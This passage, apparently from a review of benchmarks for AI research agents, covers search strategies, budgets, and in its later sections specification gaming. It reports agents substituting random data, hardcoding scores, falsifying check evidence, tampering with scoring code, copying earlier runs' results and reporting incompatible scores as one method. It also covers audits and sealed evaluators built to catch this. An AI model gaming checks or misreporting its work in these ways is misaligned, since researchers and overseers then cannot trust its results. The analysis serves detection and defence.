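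Garikaparthi and colleagues found that agents check whether a process exists or the GPU is busy, instead of whether the work is advancing. Simple instructions in the prompt did not fix this. A scaffold could compare each log with its previous version and raise an alarm when nothing has changed, so the failure isn't entirely due to the model.

### Whether repair should count as research

Moukpe and colleagues treat repair as part of the task. Published code is often untidy, and anyone building on it has to deal with that. An agent that works only in a carefully prepared environment would be of limited use to a researcher with a folder of old code.

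Garikaparthi and colleagues regard a broken environment as a confound, because a failed installation is little evidence of whether an agent can think of and test a new method. Version conflicts are especially arbitrary, since a software update could lower an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed.

But preparation did not remove the problem. In the hinted materials-science run, the agent still used much of its budget dealing with incompatible versions of two libraries. In the image-and-text run, it could not unpack a file of model weights. Some repair is also hard to separate from research. The numerical fault in the category-learning run was in the agent's own code, so preparation could not have prevented it.

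MLS-Bench comes closest to removing the need to repair software, but agents still do worse than the best existing methods. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models on the full benchmark, scored 36.0, compared with 42.6 for those methods. Lyu and colleagues also tried giving agents web search, detailed derivations from the papers behind the existing methods, or background theory. The gains were modest, and ordinary rounds of revision matched them. So neither broken software nor missing knowledge fully explains the agents' difficulties.

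DeltaML-Bench has some evidence that broken software encourages specification gaming as well as slowing agents down. Moukpe and colleagues found repeated technical failures in 89% of the runs they flagged for specification gaming. They give no comparable figure for honest runs, so the failures may be common in all runs.

Running the same tasks with and without a prepared environment would directly measure how much repair work affects agents' results, but none of the four teams reports this comparison. Until one does, the most useful compromise is probably to keep the untidy repositories and report how far each run got. ResearchGym already does part of this by reporting completed sub-tasks and wins separately.

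### Two ways to speed up a packet scheduler

The agents in FrontierCS 2 are about a year newer than GPT-5, and one of its tasks shows what an agent can achieve when it understands a repository well. The task is based on BBQ, the circuit that must choose, millions of times per second, which data packet a network device sends next. Each packet has a priority, and the circuit uses a tree of bits to mark which priorities are in use. Each bit has a counter for the packets below it, so the circuit can clear the bit when the last of those packets leaves.

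The agent rewrites the logic for the levels of this tree. Its circuit must be correct and must beat the original on throughput and worst-case delay at every tree size, including a larger one that the agent never sees during development. The speed depends heavily on the clock. Each cycle must last long enough for signals to travel along every path through the circuit, so

$$T \geq \max_i d_i$$

where $T$ is the length of a cycle and $d_i$ is the delay along path $i$. If three paths take 4, 3 and 2 nanoseconds, speeding up the last one achieves nothing. Halving the first allows a cycle of 3 nanoseconds, at which point the second path sets the limit.

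In the original circuit's smaller trees, the slowest path starts by reading a counter from memory. The previous operation may have just changed that counter, so the circuit has to check the value against recent updates before using it. Mang and colleagues describe two agents' changes to this step. Gemini 4 Argon left the counters in memory but had the circuit run the check while the read was still under way. Claude Opus 5.5 moved the counters into registers, small storage cells within the circuit's logic, and updated a whole level of the tree in one cycle. On the trees it could test, no operation had to wait for a read.

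Both designs handled more operations per second than the original on every tree. Gemini 4 Argon's circuit stayed about the same size as the original, while Claude Opus 5.5's was faster but larger. GPT-6.1 Sol was the only other agent to pass. Some of the agents that failed had also removed the slow read by moving the counters into registers, but they didn't keep the rest of the circuit fast enough, and their circuits were slower than the original on the largest tree.

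## Experimenting under time and token limits

Once an agent can run a repository and measure its result, it uses its remaining time and tokens for experiments. In each experiment, it proposes a change, edits the code, runs it, reads the score, and keeps or discards the change. It repeats this, using what it has learned, until it reaches a limit or decides to submit.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, is a very simple version of this loop. The agent edits a script that trains a language model on one GPU. According to *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), every training run lasts exactly five minutes and ends by measuring how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. This measurement does not depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can compare quite different designs.

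programmerraja's *Autoresearch* goes through the steps. The agent reads a file of instructions, thinks of a hypothesis (such as setting the model's depth to 10), edits the training script and saves the edit with Git, a program that records versions of code. It trains the model and looks up the score. If the score has improved, the edit stays. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version and records the attempt as discarded. A cycle takes five to seven minutes, so twelve hours are enough for roughly 100 to 140 experiments.

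The five-minute rule also affects which changes the agent keeps. A larger model trains on less text in five minutes, so the agent will discard a change that would have helped only with longer training.

### Keeping one version or many

Autoresearch keeps only the best version so far, a strategy known as greedy hill-climbing. It can miss improvements that take two steps if the first step makes the score worse. Suppose a larger model would beat the current one, but only with a lower learning rate, and either change alone hurts the score. The agent will discard whichever change it tries first.

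An agent that searches a tree keeps its earlier versions and can branch off from any of them. AIDE, one such agent, writes several first drafts. It then usually improves the version with the best score, but sometimes tries to repair a broken version picked at random. The AI Scientist v2 divides its experiments into four stages: 10% for a basic implementation, 20% for tuning settings, 50% for more creative research and 20% for refinement. It also keeps a journal of what has worked and failed. A drawback of branching is that some experiments go to lower-scoring versions that may never catch up.

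The six agents in *FML-bench* all use GPT-5.4 and the same simple code editor, so differences in their scores should come mostly from how they search. The AI Scientist v2 and autoresearch nearly tied for first place at about 0.19. AIDE scored 0.178, and OpenEvolve, which evolves a population of programs, scored 0.151. The original AI Scientist and AIRA tied for last at 0.132. The original AI Scientist plans a batch of ideas before testing them one by one, while AIRA uses a more theoretically grounded tree search.

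Of the two leaders, autoresearch first beat the baseline after about nine experiments on average, and the AI Scientist v2 after about 16. The AI Scientist v2 made 30% of its gains in the second half of its runs, compared with 19% for autoresearch.

The benchmark's builders think the best strategy depends on how many easy improvements a task offers. If many small edits help, a greedy agent collects them quickly. If most edits fail, it gets stuck, while an agent with several branches has more ways forward. They split the 18 tasks in half on this basis. The averages for each half, calculated from the scores on individual tasks, fit the explanation:

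| Agent | Nine tasks with many easy improvements | Nine tasks with few |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (greedy) | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| The AI Scientist v2 (tree) | 0.318 | 0.067 |

However, two tasks account for almost all of the tree search's lead in the right-hand column. In one, recognising coloured digits, results varied widely between attempts. In the other, training an image network without labels, the tree search raised accuracy by 11.3 points on average and autoresearch by 0.3. Both results varied little between attempts, so this looks like a real case of a greedy agent getting stuck. The builders also used the same runs to measure how many easy improvements each task offers, so the explanation still needs a test on new tasks.

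They built the adaptive agent mentioned earlier on this idea. It starts greedily and, after a long enough stretch without progress, opens several branches from its best candidates and works on them in turn. Its lead over the other six agents is only about one standard error.

An earlier version of *FML-bench*, from February 2026, had only eight tasks and concluded that broad exploration works best. That comparison mixed different language models, and the narrowest explorer, Claude Code, completed only 7% of its allotted steps. The newest version uses the same measure of breadth, which is how much an agent's versions of the code differ from one another. Over 324 runs, breadth had a correlation of 0.09 with the final score, too weak to distinguish from zero, and the number of tokens had a correlation of −0.005. Runs that beat the baseline early tended to finish higher, but this result pools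 all the tasks, and an easy task will produce both early and large gains.

Agents that use tree search did less well in a comparison on medical data. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents the same model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and 12 hours for each of 15 prediction tasks. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, scored 0.517 without any special search procedure and 0.518 with instructions to follow the autoresearch loop. AIDE scored 0.474 and the AI Scientist v2 0.355, both below the 0.487 of simple models with fixed settings. The AI Scientist v2's score rises to 0.467 if we leave out the 12 of its 45 runs that ended without a valid submission. Unlike in *FML-bench*, the agents did not share a code editor, so AIDE's lower score may be due as much to how it writes code as to how it searches.

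### What the budgets allow

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the oldest benchmark in the table below, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven hand-made research-engineering tasks, each with a starting solution and a way to check their scores.

| Benchmark | Limit on one run | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1GC-7RC | 40 to 120 minutes, depending on the task | One A100 |
| AI4AI-Bench | 4 hours, before up to 12 hours of retraining | One B300 |
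| FrontierCS 2 | 5 hours | Depends on the task |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours for human experts | One to six H100s |
| DeltaML-Bench | 6 or 12 hours, and 100 million tokens | One H100 |
| ResearchGym | 12 hours and $10 in model fees | One A100 |
| AutoResearchExam | 24 hours | Depends on the task |
| FML-bench | 100 experiments of up to 40 minutes each | One A100 |
| MLS-Bench | Three tests | H100 |

How an agent should work depends on whether the limit is set in experiments, time or money. In FML-bench, only experiments count toward the limit, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. Under a time limit, thinking leaves less time for training. Under a limit on model spending, waiting for a long training job is free, but reading a long log costs money. ResearchGym's $10 budget bought GPT-5 about 40 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens, according to Garikaparthi and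 colleagues.

The number of experiments an agent can run in the time allowed also varies widely. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 averaged 8.4 attempts at a task's main sub-task in up to 12 hours, while autoresearch could finish more than 100 experiments in that time. On the slowest DeltaML-Bench repositories, which may need up to 24 hours of training, an agent can't finish one full training run, so it has to shorten the training or judge a change from its early results.

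### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in two scaffolds

Moukpe and colleagues adapted DeltaML-Bench's standard scaffold, Modular, from RE-Bench. It assembles the prompt, asks the model for its next action, checks or selects among the answers, and runs the chosen tool. They designed the search-based scaffold themselves and called it ARG, the initials of their organisation, the Algorithmic Research Group. The scaffold branches and backtracks, analyses failures before trying to fix them, and chooses what to keep in the model's limited memory.

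Each combination of a model (GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4) and a scaffold also had two 12-hour runs per task, in addition to the four six-hour runs described earlier. The scheduled time for each set of runs totals 24 hours per task.

| Model and scaffold | Runs per task | Success rate | Average hours used | Average tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 4 × 6 hours | 9.4% | 4.2 | 11.2 |
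| GPT-5, ARG | 4 × 6 hours | 33.9% | 2.4 | 10.3 |
| GPT-5, Modular | 2 × 12 hours | 15.6% | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, ARG | 2 × 12 hours | 49.0% | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 4 × 6 hours | 24.5% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 4 × 6 hours | 30.2% | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 2 × 12 hours | 22.9% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 2 × 12 hours | 19.8% | 0.8 | 2.9 |

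GPT-5 succeeded more than three times as often with ARG as with Modular, in a little over half the time and with a similar number of tokens. Its success rate was higher with ARG in every kind of task. In the six-hour runs, the rate rose from 6.2% with Modular to 40.6% with ARG on time series, and from 0% to 17.9% on graphs and molecules.

In the six-hour runs, ARG raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on tables and similar data from 25.0% to 52.8%, but lowered it on time series from 25.0% to 18.8%. In the 12-hour runs, Claude did slightly worse with ARG than with Modular. The 12-hour ARG runs lasted only 0.8 hours on average, half as long as the six-hour ones, and used a third of the tokens. Stopping early may explain the drop, but Moukpe and colleagues could not establish the cause. Claude's Modular figures are also doubtful, because an audit flagged a third to a half of those runs for specification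 gaming. On one task, all four six-hour runs appear as both successes and violations.

The experiment can't show which part of ARG helped GPT-5, because ARG differs from the Modular scaffold in search, debugging and memory, and Moukpe and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The scaffold mattered much less when Bespoke Labs ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in three scaffolds on five AutoResearchExam tasks. They found only slight differences, and the same model was ahead in each scaffold. ARG's large advantage may therefore come as much from GPT-5's poor fit with the Modular scaffold as from the benefits of tree search.

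### Whether longer runs explain the higher success rate

Moukpe and colleagues warn against attributing the rise from 33.9% to 49.0% to the six extra hours, because the number of runs also changed. The recorded running times are a stronger reason for caution, because GPT-5's runs with ARG under the 12-hour limit lasted only 3.4 hours on average, so most of them would have fitted within the shorter limit.

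On 23 of the 48 tasks, these runs averaged between 30 and 72 minutes under both limits. With two runs per task, no run on these tasks can have lasted more than two hours and 24 minutes. None of the 46 longer-limit runs on these tasks used the extra six hours, yet the success rate rose from 36% to 52%.

Something else must have caused that rise. Some of it could be luck, since 46 runs are a small sample. The agent may also have planned differently under a longer limit, or the scaffold's settings may have differed. ARG has its own limits on iterations, debugging and waiting, which Moukpe and colleagues adjusted to suit the task. A cleaner experiment would fix those settings and the number of runs, and change only the time limit.

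### More attempts or longer ones

A user with 24 hours of computing for each task might care less about the success rate than about task coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeds. If every task were equally hard and each run succeeded independently with probability $p$, then $n$ runs per task would give

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If runs succeeded independently, four with a 33.9% success rate would cover about 81% of the tasks, and two with a 49.0% success rate would cover about 74%. More attempts did cover more tasks, but GPT-5 with ARG covered only 62.5% in four runs and 56.2% in two, each about 18 percentage points below the prediction.

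The reason is that the tasks are far from equally hard. This table compares the six-hour results with what equal difficulty would predict:

| Successful runs out of four | Tasks expected if equally hard | Tasks observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 18 |
| 1 | 18.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 7 |

GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at seven tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, the expected number would be less than one. It also failed every attempt on twice as many tasks as expected under that assumption. Repeating an easy task doesn't increase coverage after the first success, and repeating a nearly impossible one rarely does.

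With two runs per task, the shortfall measures how unequal the tasks are. If $p$ varies from task to task with an average of $\bar p$, then

$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-\bar p)^2-\text{Var}(p)$$

so the gap between 74.0% and 56.2% is the variance of $p$, about 0.18. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.42. The largest possible value is 0.5, which would mean that the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others. The 12-hour results are close to that extreme. Both runs succeeded on 20 tasks, neither did on 21, and only seven tasks had one success and one failure.

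An average success rate of 49% is therefore a poor predictor of success on a particular task. If the agent has failed twice on a task, its chance of succeeding on a third attempt is much lower than 49%.

The six-hour results also allow a comparison with the number of attempts held at two. If a task had one success in four runs, a random pair of those runs includes it half the time. If it had two successes, a random pair includes at least one of them five times out of six. With three or four successes, every pair includes one. The expected coverage from two six-hour runs is then

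$$\frac{12\times\frac{1}{2}+8\times\frac{5}{6}+3+7}{48}\approx 47\%$$

Two more six-hour runs raise coverage by about 15 points, to 62.5%. Doubling the time limit instead raises it by about 9 points, to 56.2%, but the running times were short, so the longer limit probably did not cause the gain.

Although both arrangements allowed 24 hours per task, four six-hour runs used about 9.6 hours and 41 million tokens, while two 12-hour runs used about 6.8 hours and 32 million tokens. Some of the extra coverage from four attempts therefore reflects more work.

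### Returns to a larger budget

In 2024, extra time helped human experts more than AI agents on the RE-Bench tasks. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and compared them with attempts by agents using o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With two hours in total for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

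These times are totals over several attempts, and only the best attempt counts. A 32-hour human result, for example, is the best of four people's eight-hour attempts. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. Both models found a faster version of one GPU program than any of the nine experts who tried. Counting only the best attempt favors agents whose results vary this much, which makes the experts' lead at 32 hours more impressive.

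GPT-5 also gained little from longer runs in ResearchGym. Its progress typically levelled off after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries. The best runs had the least room to improve, so a weaker run might have gained more from the extra time, or from a fresh start.

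The agents probably plateaued partly because they kept trying similar ideas. In more than 20 runs on the category-learning task, every method combined a small trained add-on with a penalty for changing important parameters. The number of experiments overstates how much agents gain from extra hours spent on variations of one idea.

Another way to fit more experiments into 12 hours is to run them in parallel. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a tool for this, the share of sub-tasks it completed fell from 26.5% to 11.2%, because it spent its time on problems with coordinating the jobs.

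Newer agents make better use of a long run, and the best no longer plateau early as agents did in ResearchGym. In AutoResearchExam, hidden scores kept rising for the full 24 hours, and about 79% of Muse Spark 1.3's runs still improved after the twelfth hour. The benchmark has no human experts, so it can't show whether people would still pull ahead over a longer period.

Bespoke Labs also tested how agents use the time in long runs. They condensed what agents had learned in those runs into a one-sentence hint and gave it to an agent limited to 200 turns. Over 22 tasks, the hint raised Claude Opus 5's score from 0.441 to 0.547, while a full run without the hint reached 0.592. The hint therefore produced about 70% of the gain from the longer run, which suggests that agents spend much of their time finding out what works and relatively little carrying it out.

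Because agents improve at different speeds, the choice of budget can decide which one wins. GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution and led AutoResearchExam for about the first three hours, before Claude Fable 5.1 overtook it. Fable did not lead on the benchmark's time-weighted average until about hour 22, so Astra would have won a six-hour version. If the averages crossed at that point, Fable needed 19 hours to offset the lead Astra built in three, which means Fable's lead over those hours was on average about a sixth as large as Astra's.

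Mang and colleagues found a similar change in FrontierCS 2 when they compared agents by the cost of a run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest, though DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because its runs may have cost more than recorded. For each budget, they counted a run as a failure if it was still going when it reached that cost. They applied these cut-offs after the runs had finished, so the agents did not know about them. An agent told it had only a few dollars to spend might submit its first working patch instead of continuing to improve it, so expensive agents could do better under a small budget than these results suggest.

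## Invalid improvements and how they are detected

An agent can finish within its budget and report a score well above the baseline without improving anything. Specification gaming means raising the measured score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by testing a model on invented data. An agent can also inflate its score by mistake, for example by measuring its forecasts over the wrong period. Choosing the luckiest of many variants also produces gains that don't last, even though the agent has measured a real model on real data.

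Different causes of invalid improvements call for different checks. Repeating the experiment exposes luck, but it may not catch a program that invents its test data, because the program can produce the same excellent score every time. An independent evaluator with the real data would expose the invented score and most honest errors too, without having to establish the agent's intentions, which is hard to do from a log.

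### Flagged runs in DeltaML-Bench

Moukpe and colleagues audited every combination of model and scaffold for specification gaming. The counts below follow from their percentages.

| Model and scaffold | Six-hour runs flagged | 12-hour runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 33.3% (64 of 192) | 47.9% (46 of 96) |
| GPT-5, Modular | 10.9% (21 of 192) | 9.4% (9 of 96) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 0% | 0% |
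| GPT-5, ARG | 0% | 0% |

The audit flagged 140 of the 576 runs in the standard Modular scaffold and none of the 576 in ARG, the search-based one. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Moukpe and colleagues warn against concluding that ARG prevents gaming in general.

Newer models also take shortcuts when a task offers them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes an experiment with three machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each gain was legitimate. The share of runs with an illegitimate gain ranged from 20.8% for a Kimi model to 76.1% for a Claude Opus model. Adding a rule about valid results to the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but changed the other six agents' rates by less than 10 percentage points in either direction. Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these rates are weak evidence of how often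 agents would cheat in an ordinary repository.

Moukpe and colleagues sorted 45 of their flagged runs into overlapping categories:

- In 23 runs, the agent replaced the real data with random or generated data.
- In 15, it replaced the required model with a much simpler one.
- In 12, its code returned a fixed number instead of a measured one.
- In 8, it falsified evidence that the automatic checks look at.
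- In 4, it built the baseline value into invented data.

These runs are only about a third of the 140, and Moukpe and colleagues do not say how they chose them, so the proportions are a rough guide. The second category is also less clear-cut than the others. A simple model that really beats a complicated one on the real data is a useful result, and a benchmark with looser rules, such as AI4AI-Bench, would reward it.

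Most of the flagged runs involved repeated technical failures, and agents tended to decide to game after using 60% of their budget. Moukpe and colleagues also report higher rates of gaming on tasks with graph neural networks and on tasks where the baseline accuracy was already above 95%. They stress that none of these patterns shows a cause. A hard task could easily produce technical failures, long runs and gaming all at once.

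Some of these patterns fit poorly with the detailed results. The audit flagged all four of Claude's six-hour Modular runs on the news-summarising task, but those runs lasted only about 15 minutes on average, or 4% of the time limit. Moukpe and colleagues report a gaming rate 3.2 times as high for graph networks as for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. But in Claude's six-hour Modular runs, the rate was 32.1% on graph and molecular tasks and 34.8% on image tasks. These task groups do not match the two network types exactly, but a threefold difference should probably still be visible.

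### A run that ended in invented data

The best-documented case is the molecule run mentioned earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 4's program hung while loading PyTorch. The agent had to predict a property of each molecule in the ZINC dataset with an average error below 0.065.

The agent worked on the real task for about four and a half hours. It read the paper and the code, tried to train the repository's model and dealt with a series of errors. When training kept running out of time, it switched to a simpler model, then an even simpler one. After tracing the problem to PyTorch, it gave up on the real data. Within a couple of minutes, it wrote a program that generated random numbers and computed an error on them. The program also falsified some of the evidence meant for the checks. The agent reported an error of 0.0264, a 59% improvement, and described the run as a success.

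A language model later graded the log and marked the run as failed, and DeltaML-Bench records no success on this task for any model or scaffold. The agent would also have scored zero if it had reported that its environment was broken, so cheating could not lower its score.

### The audit and its unknown error rates

Because the agent's own code takes part in the scoring, Moukpe and colleagues need other evidence that a score is real. They collect it in four ways:

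- A program searches the submitted code for warning signs, such as a result typed in as a fixed number.
- A second program looks for traces of real training, including a saved model, a log in which the training loss falls, and recent file dates.
- In an optional check, a language model reads the code and judges whether it really trains and evaluates a model.
- After the run, a language model examines the full log and gives it a pass or a fail.

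Serious violations invalidate the result, and lesser ones, such as a missing log, mark it for review.

Moukpe and colleagues did not measure how often this audit misses gaming or flags an honest run. Without those two error rates, the share of flagged runs does not reveal the share of runs with gaming. Let $g$ be the true share of runs with gaming, $s$ the share of those that the audit catches, and $f$ the share of honest runs that it flags by mistake. Then

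$$\text{flagged share} = s\,g + f\,(1-g)$$

The audit flagged 33.3% of Claude's six-hour Modular runs. If the audit catches 80% of gaming and never flags an honest run, the true rate of gaming is about 42%. If it catches 80% but also flags 20% of honest runs, the true rate is about 22%. The flagged share for ARG was zero, which could mean either that the agents never gamed or that the audit missed every case.

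Research on similar detectors suggests that Moukpe and colleagues' audit could have a high error rate. In a test reported in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged 40 runs from the task description, the log and the outcome. It missed 65% of the runs that involved gaming and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which is worse than chance. The audit is probably more accurate because it also examines the files that training leaves behind.

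False alarms were much rarer in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), where only 3.5% of honest runs were unanimously judged to be gaming. But the language models tended to dismiss degenerate solutions as merely poor engineering, and they sometimes relied too much on the agent's own account. A stronger detector should help, since *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that a more capable language model is better at separating gaming from honest failure. DeltaML-Bench's optional code check uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, both from 2024.

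### Unflagged results that look invalid

Moukpe and colleagues' results for individual tasks allow a rough test of the audit. The calculations below use only their published averages and rates, but do not appear in their paper.

In the news-summarising task, the baseline is a ROUGE-L score of 27.4. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words, the generated summary has $n$ and the human one has $m$, the usual form of the score is

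$$\text{ROUGE-L} = 100\times\frac{2L}{n+m}$$

GPT-5 in the Modular scaffold succeeded in one of its four six-hour runs on this task, and its average gain over the four was 66.241%. The other three runs count as zero, so the successful run gained four times as much:

$$4\times 66.241\% \approx 265\%, \qquad 27.4\times(1+2.6496)\approx 100.0$$

A perfect score of 100 requires every summary to contain the same words as the human one in the same order, which no summarising system could achieve on real news articles. A fault in the evaluation, such as comparing the human summaries with themselves, would produce this score. The fault may have been an honest mistake, but the result is still invalid. The audit did not flag any of the four runs.

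Without this one run, GPT-5's average gain over the 48 tasks in this setting falls from 2.6% to 1.2%.

ARG has doubtful results as well. One task uses a graph neural network to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Successful runs gained less than 1% in every other combination of model, scaffold and time limit, but GPT-5's two 12-hour runs with ARG gained 30.7% on average. If the task measures accuracy, as work on MNIST usually does, a gain that large requires a baseline below 77%, while published methods normally exceed 90%. The audit flagged neither run. This result and the implausible 40% cut in forecasting error described earlier make ARG's clean record less reassuring.

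The tables also count some flagged runs as successes. On the task mentioned earlier, which involves spotting defects in industrial products, all four of Claude's six-hour Modular runs are listed as both flagged and successful. Their average gain is zero, but a success requires a positive gain, so the entries contradict each other. Perhaps the scores were set to zero after the audit but the success rate was not updated. Counting the four runs as failures would lower Claude's overall success rate in this setting from 24.5% to 22.4%.

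The other case is York Urban, a dataset for finding straight lines in photographs. Both of Claude's 12-hour Modular runs count as successes, although the audit flagged one of them. On the remaining tasks, the success and gaming rates never total more than 100%, so Moukpe and colleagues may have excluded flagged runs there, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

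It is safer to stop agents from influencing the measurement in the first place. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested how well this works on three small machine-learning tasks in which the agent could edit the files in its workspace. They considered two weak points: the test data and the code that computes the score.

Atinafu and Cohen found that agents tampered with the scoring code in about half of the runs when it was unprotected. When they computed the score with a clean copy kept outside the workspace, none of the tampering affected the result, but median running time rose by about 25 to 31%.

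The experiments also included scripted attacks on both weak points. Protecting only the scoring code or only the test data left the other exposed, while using both protections stopped every attack. The control runs produced no false alarms, but this was an easy test because the control agent made no edits. The experiments also used small models, and a stronger agent might find attacks that neither protection covers.

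FrontierCS 2 separates the agent from the measurement more thoroughly. Mang and colleagues keep the evaluator, the held-out workloads and the original authors' code in a separate sandbox. The agent's sandbox can reach only a small program that passes on the agent's patches and language model calls. A patch may change only the files that held the deleted code. For tasks that need a graphics processor, the agent can develop on one, but the official measurements run on another that it cannot use.

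AI4AI-Bench (Chi et al.) reruns the submitted code in a fresh container, and its evaluator has no connection to the agent's workspace. A trick like the one in the ZINC run would fail here because a model trained on random numbers does badly on real data.

Even a sealed evaluator measures only what its builders chose to measure. In one AI4AI-Bench task, the agent trains an image generator to make more attractive pictures, as judged by a fixed scoring model. The agent can use the same model as the reward during training. The repository's own code scores 5.84, and the best submission scored 17.7.

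Scoring models of this kind usually learn from people's ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, so 17.7 is probably far outside anything in their training data. The score may reflect quirks of the scoring model more than how much people would like the pictures. Chi and colleagues also measure how well the pictures match their descriptions and how much they differ from one another, but neither affects the score. The agent did what the task required, so it would be unfair to call this cheating. The fast but larger packet-scheduler circuit is a milder example of the same problem.

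### Inspecting runs afterwards

Agents in ResearchGym can run the grading script themselves, so Garikaparthi and colleagues built an inspection agent with GPT-5 to catch abuses. After a run ends, the inspection agent reads the log, the saved versions of the code and the changed files. It tries to trace every reported number back to an actual computation, compares the grading script with the original, and looks for results combined from incompatible experiments. It then labels the run "pass", "suspicious" or "needs review", which is meant for honest mistakes and unclear cases.

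Garikaparthi and colleagues list verdicts for 40 real runs, some of them incomplete: 13 passes, 11 suspicious runs and 16 for review. They checked the suspicious runs by hand and confirmed that all 11 involved cheating. An inspection cost about $0.59 and took seven minutes on average, which is little compared with a 12-hour run.

A suspicious verdict from the inspection agent is good evidence of cheating, but a pass is much weaker evidence of honesty because nobody counted the cases the agent missed. Garikaparthi and colleagues refined the agent's instructions using six test runs, some of which contained cheating they had planted. Its good results on those runs are little evidence that it can detect forms of cheating they had not thought of.

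The inspection agent judged none of the seven Claude Code runs suspicious, although Garikaparthi and colleagues describe two Claude Code runs with clear violations. It marked six of the seven for review, so it may have detected the problems and left the decision to a person.

One of the two violations was in the image-and-text task, which scores searches in both directions. One version of the agent's method found the right text for 79.0% of images but almost never found the right image for a text. A second version did the reverse, finding the right image for 79.26% of texts. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of a single method. A sealed evaluator that ran one final submission would have exposed this, because neither version could achieve both scores.

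In the other run, the agent could not generate some data it needed to explain time-series predictions. It searched the computer, found files from earlier agents' runs and copied their results into its own folder. Garikaparthi and colleagues isolated the workspaces before the final runs to keep this from happening again. Detecting the copying requires a record of how the files got there, because the results came from real experiments and an evaluator that looked only at the finished files might well have accepted them.

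## Tuning, recalled methods and new methods

Even when a gain passes every check, the score doesn't show what kind of work produced it. The agent may have found better settings for the existing method, applied a method it already knew, or devised a new one.

The effect of better settings can be measured. Let $S(m,h)$ be the score of method $m$ with settings $h$. If the agent replaces the old method $m_0$ and its settings $h_0$ with $m_1$ and $h_1$, the gain is

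$$S(m_1,h_1)-S(m_0,h_0)=\big[S(m_0,h_0^*)-S(m_0,h_0)\big]+\big[S(m_1,h_1)-S(m_0,h_0^*)\big]$$

where $h_0^*$ stands for the best settings that an equally long search can find for the old method. The first bracket is what tuning alone would have achieved, and the second is what the change of method added. Whether that method is new is a question about history, so someone has to compare it with earlier work.

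| Source of the gain | Test | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Better settings | Tune the old method equally hard and see whether the gain disappears | Setting one term's weight in the loss to zero changes a single number but also removes part of the objective |
| A recalled method | Look for the same mechanism in earlier publications | A textbook technique applied to a problem where nobody has used it |
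| A new method | Search for earlier versions, then check that removing the new part removes the gain | Familiar parts that work well only in combination |

### Tuning against code editing

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the test for tuning on autoresearch, Karpathy's loop of five-minute training runs. They extracted 14 settings from the starting script, such as the model's depth and its learning rates, and chose a range for each. They then gave each of nine search methods 24 hours of training time, with three seeds.

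Four of these methods use no language model. Among them, TPE estimates which values tend to give good results and samples more of those, while CMA-ES samples around a moving centre and learns which settings to change together. The code-editing agent could instead rewrite anything in the script, including the model's architecture. The unchanged script scored about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better).

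| Method | Best score, average of three seeds |
|---|---|
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

TPE improved on the starting script by 0.0142, and the better code-editing agent improved on it by 0.0140, so the freedom to rewrite code gave no measurable advantage over tuning. The result is better described as a tie, because the difference of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between seeds, although Ferreira and colleagues say that the agent still falls short of TPE.

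Chi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the agent's edits behave like a search over settings. Someone would have to read the edits to confirm this, because the scores alone can't rule out a new architecture that reached the same score as a well-tuned old one.

Two methods that use a language model to guide the search often chose settings that made the training program run out of memory. This happened in 48% and 61% of their trials, even though at least one of them had access to its earlier failures. The rate was 56% for random search and 11% for TPE.

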